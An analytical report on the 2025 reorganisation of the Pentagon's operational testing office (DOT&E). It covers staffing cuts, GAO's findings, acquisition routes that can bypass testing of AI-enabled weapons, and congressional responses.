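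DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter on facilities, lists what testers still lack. They need more GPS and data-link jammers, and enough realistic mock-ups of enemy vehicles, with the coatings, camouflage and decoys an enemy would use. They also need a simulated range for autonomous systems and more people who understand software and data. According to the main report, testers examine cyberattacks more often than attacks on radio signals.

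These shortages limit what even a fully staffed office could do. A recognition model may do well on a range with three clean mock launchers but fail in a valley with 60 decoys, and statistical analysis of the range results will not reveal that weakness.

### The order of May 2025

Hegseth ordered the cuts on 27 May 2025. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended contractor support within seven days.

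Accounts of the size of the cut differ mainly because they use different measures. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) relied on a defence official's headcount. GAO later counted authorised civilian posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reports how many of those posts were filled.

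| What is counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military staff, from the official | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Authorised civilian posts, from GAO | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian posts before, authorised posts after | 106 | 30 | 72% |

The official's total of 94 included only 82 civilians, but GAO's figures imply 106. GAO included administrative staff, and the official may not have. GAO's figures are the better basis for judging the cut because its auditors checked the staffing data.

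Military Times (2026) describes a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025. But the 30 civilians and 15 military personnel in the order also add up to 45, so DOT&E may not have rehired anyone.

The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that the rest no longer needed oversight. Breaking Defense writes that 90 programmes came off a list of 173, but DOT&E's report gives 173 as the number left at the end of September. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* gives a fall from 251 to 152 without explaining why its figures differ.

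The fall of 92 therefore overstates the loss. But it is debatable whether some of the removed programs still need oversight. POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, objects in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that DOT&E dropped oversight of the Army's new XM7 rifle, which introduces a new type of ammunition, as the M16 did.

Hegseth projected savings of more than $300 million a year, but staff pay can account for only a small part of that. If each of the 96 abolished posts cost $250,000 a year (an assumed figure), abolishing them would save $24 million. Most of the rest would have to come from contracts and other activities. The Pentagon has not published its calculation. The Sergeant York cost as much as six years of the projected savings, even before adjusting for inflation.

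### What GAO found

From January to June 2026, GAO examined the reorganisation. Its auditors compared staffing data from before and after the order, interviewed officials in DOT&E and the deputy secretary's office, and reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit contractor that holds DOT&E's test data. They did not retest any weapons or compare the quality of test plans before and after the cuts.

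The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, work in unfamiliar fields, or both. A crude calculation also suggests a heavier workload, with 2.5 programmes for each filled civilian post at DOT&E before the cuts and 5.8 for each authorised one afterwards, even though the list of programmes was shorter by then. The calculation leaves out military staff and counts a bomber and a radio as equal amounts of work.

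Action officers mentioned gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which is needed to judge whether a drone's jamming test was hard enough. Military Times reports that the reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, while creating new units for cyber and space. The office therefore protected some relevant skills, but experts on network intrusion may not know how Russian jammers work.

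Losing the contractor cut off access to the central store of test data for about two months, while officers were taking over programmes from departed colleagues. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, whose rank was roughly equivalent to a two-star general's. GAO found that the services had taken DOT&E more seriously because of this rank.

According to GAO, the officers believe the cuts raise the risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented flaws. The officers know the work better than anyone, but they also have an interest in a larger office. There is strong evidence that the workload has grown, but only indirect evidence so far that weapons have become worse.

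### How faster routes can avoid a test

The middle tier of acquisition is a purchasing route for building prototypes or fielding weapons within about five years. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on DOT&E's oversight list. If a fifth of them, about 22, had a serious weakness and DOT&E had chosen its 15 at random, it would be overseeing about three of the 22. Choosing the riskiest programmes should cover more of them, but that requires knowing which programmes are riskiest.

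The reorganisation, to which Military Times attributes this gap, is only part of the explanation, because the law does not explicitly put middle-tier programmes under DOT&E's oversight. Congress had already given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to monitor more of them. No published figure shows how many the office covered before the cuts.

Major programmes must complete an operational test before full-rate production, but the middle tier is designed to be separate from those programmes. DOT&E can still add a middle-tier programme to its list. If it doesn't, the service that wants the weapon can decide how hard the test should be and whether the result is good enough. Action officers told GAO they feared that the services would choose the middle tier for this reason. GAO did not report a proven case of this.

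Software can also miss the test because it has no production line, and so no move from small batches to full-rate production before which to require a test result. The software pathway, which the Pentagon requires for most software-intensive programmes, has a planning phase and then repeated cycles of development and delivery. A targeting tool could start as a small trial and reach thousands of users through updates, none of which seemed large enough to need a new operational test.

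Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well the pathway's rules guide AI programmes. They traced a hypothetical targeting system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals through the planning phase, alongside a conventional flight-planning program. At each stage, they rated the guidance on matters such as data, testing and human oversight as explicit, partial or absent.

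They concluded that the pathway is a workable basis for testing AI, so their study does not show that it lets programmes skip operational tests. But they found that much of the guidance on AI is in supplementary documents, separate from the plans that a programme must produce. The rules require the targeting programme to protect its training data and negotiate rights to it, for example, but set no standard for tracing the data's origin or for labelling accuracy. An office could complete its paperwork without checking whether an enemy had planted some of the training pictures.

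The ratings are the researchers' judgements about an imaginary programme, and real offices may do better or worse. Their list of principal documents also leaves out DOT&E's AI manual, so the study may underestimate the available guidance. But since two researchers looking for AI guidance left the manual out, a busy programme office could overlook it too, especially if nobody from DOT&E reviews its plans.

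### The case for the cuts

Hegseth mainly argued that DOT&E duplicated other work and slowed deliveries. DefenseScoop reported that he said the reorganisation would help troops "get what they need faster". In November 2025 he said the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in purchasing to reduce the risk in operations.

The duplication argument has some merit. The services already have professional test agencies, and DOT&E's staff partly review others' work. DOT&E wants to reduce or even eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing, so that evidence from one stage can be used in the next. A smaller office might be enough if less testing were repeated.

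But a second opinion is useful because it comes from someone else. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that military testers ultimately answer to the service whose weapon they are testing. The arrangement also works only if the services have enough testers. The letter from Congress refers to the services reducing their test capabilities, and DOT&E plans to study the effects of recent cuts across the whole testing workforce. Cuts to both DOT&E and the services' testing are hard to justify as removing duplication.

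Complaints that DOT&E delays programmes are much older than Hegseth's order. Congress considered abolishing the office in the 1990s, and a draft provision two decades later would have required it not to impede programmes unnecessarily. Both attempts failed. According to Responsible Statecraft, independent assessments found that the office's testing did not cause undue delay or expense. A few programmes could still have been badly delayed, but Hegseth's order does not name any.

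The Pentagon can speed up testing without removing testers. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended adapting safety rules to uncrewed systems, because their crashes put fewer lives at risk than those of crewed aircraft. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and using digital replicas of weapons. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five, and rejected one. According to the letter, it had not carried out any of them by August 2026. Involving testers earlier also requires them to have time for the meetings.

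The defence of the cuts would be much stronger if the Pentagon published the internal review behind the order. That review could show how often DOT&E's conclusions differed from those of the services' testers, and how many days DOT&E's work added. If the conclusions almost never differed, cutting the office would be easier to justify. Without those numbers, the size of the reduction looks arbitrary.

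### Harm documented and harm feared

The documented harm is to oversight itself, through lost expertise, interrupted access to data and a heavier workload. GAO also found that staff had less secure workspace for classified programmes, which probably include some of the most advanced AI. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of troops receiving a weapon with an undetected problem. The letter from Congress makes the critics' case at length but names no AI purchase that the cuts have damaged.

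This is limited reassurance, because the fear is that DOT&E will miss flaws, and missed flaws will not appear in its reports. The annual report is also inconclusive because the cuts affected only the last four months of the year it covers.

The risk for AI is greatest where a test needs scarce expertise and the service has little reason to make the test harder. For example, an inexperienced reviewer might accept a jamming trial for a recognition drone that blocks the control link but not satellite navigation. Specialist red teams like SABER's could provide some of the missing expertise, but they do not decide which programmes must undergo their tests.

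### Congress's response

Congress has objected to the cuts but has not reversed them. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, including contracts for outside analysts. The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft. Lawmakers had also asked for a report on the reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but DOT&E had not submitted it by May.

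In late July 2026, the Pentagon removed 25 years of DOT&E's annual reports from public view. It said that adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, since language models make that work much easier. But Responsible Statecraft found that many of the files were still available to anyone with the right link, so the change was more likely to hinder ordinary readers than foreign intelligence services. The removal also weakens DOT&E, which depends on other people reading its findings.

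Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth on 12 August to restore the staff and the reports. They sent him 26 questions, including who had calculated the savings and whether defence companies had helped choose which programmes to remove from the oversight list.

GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes. Such a requirement would make it harder to avoid DOT&E oversight by choosing a faster route. It would also require more staff, because adding the other 95 or so efforts to the current list would give each of the 30 authorised civilians about nine programmes to watch.
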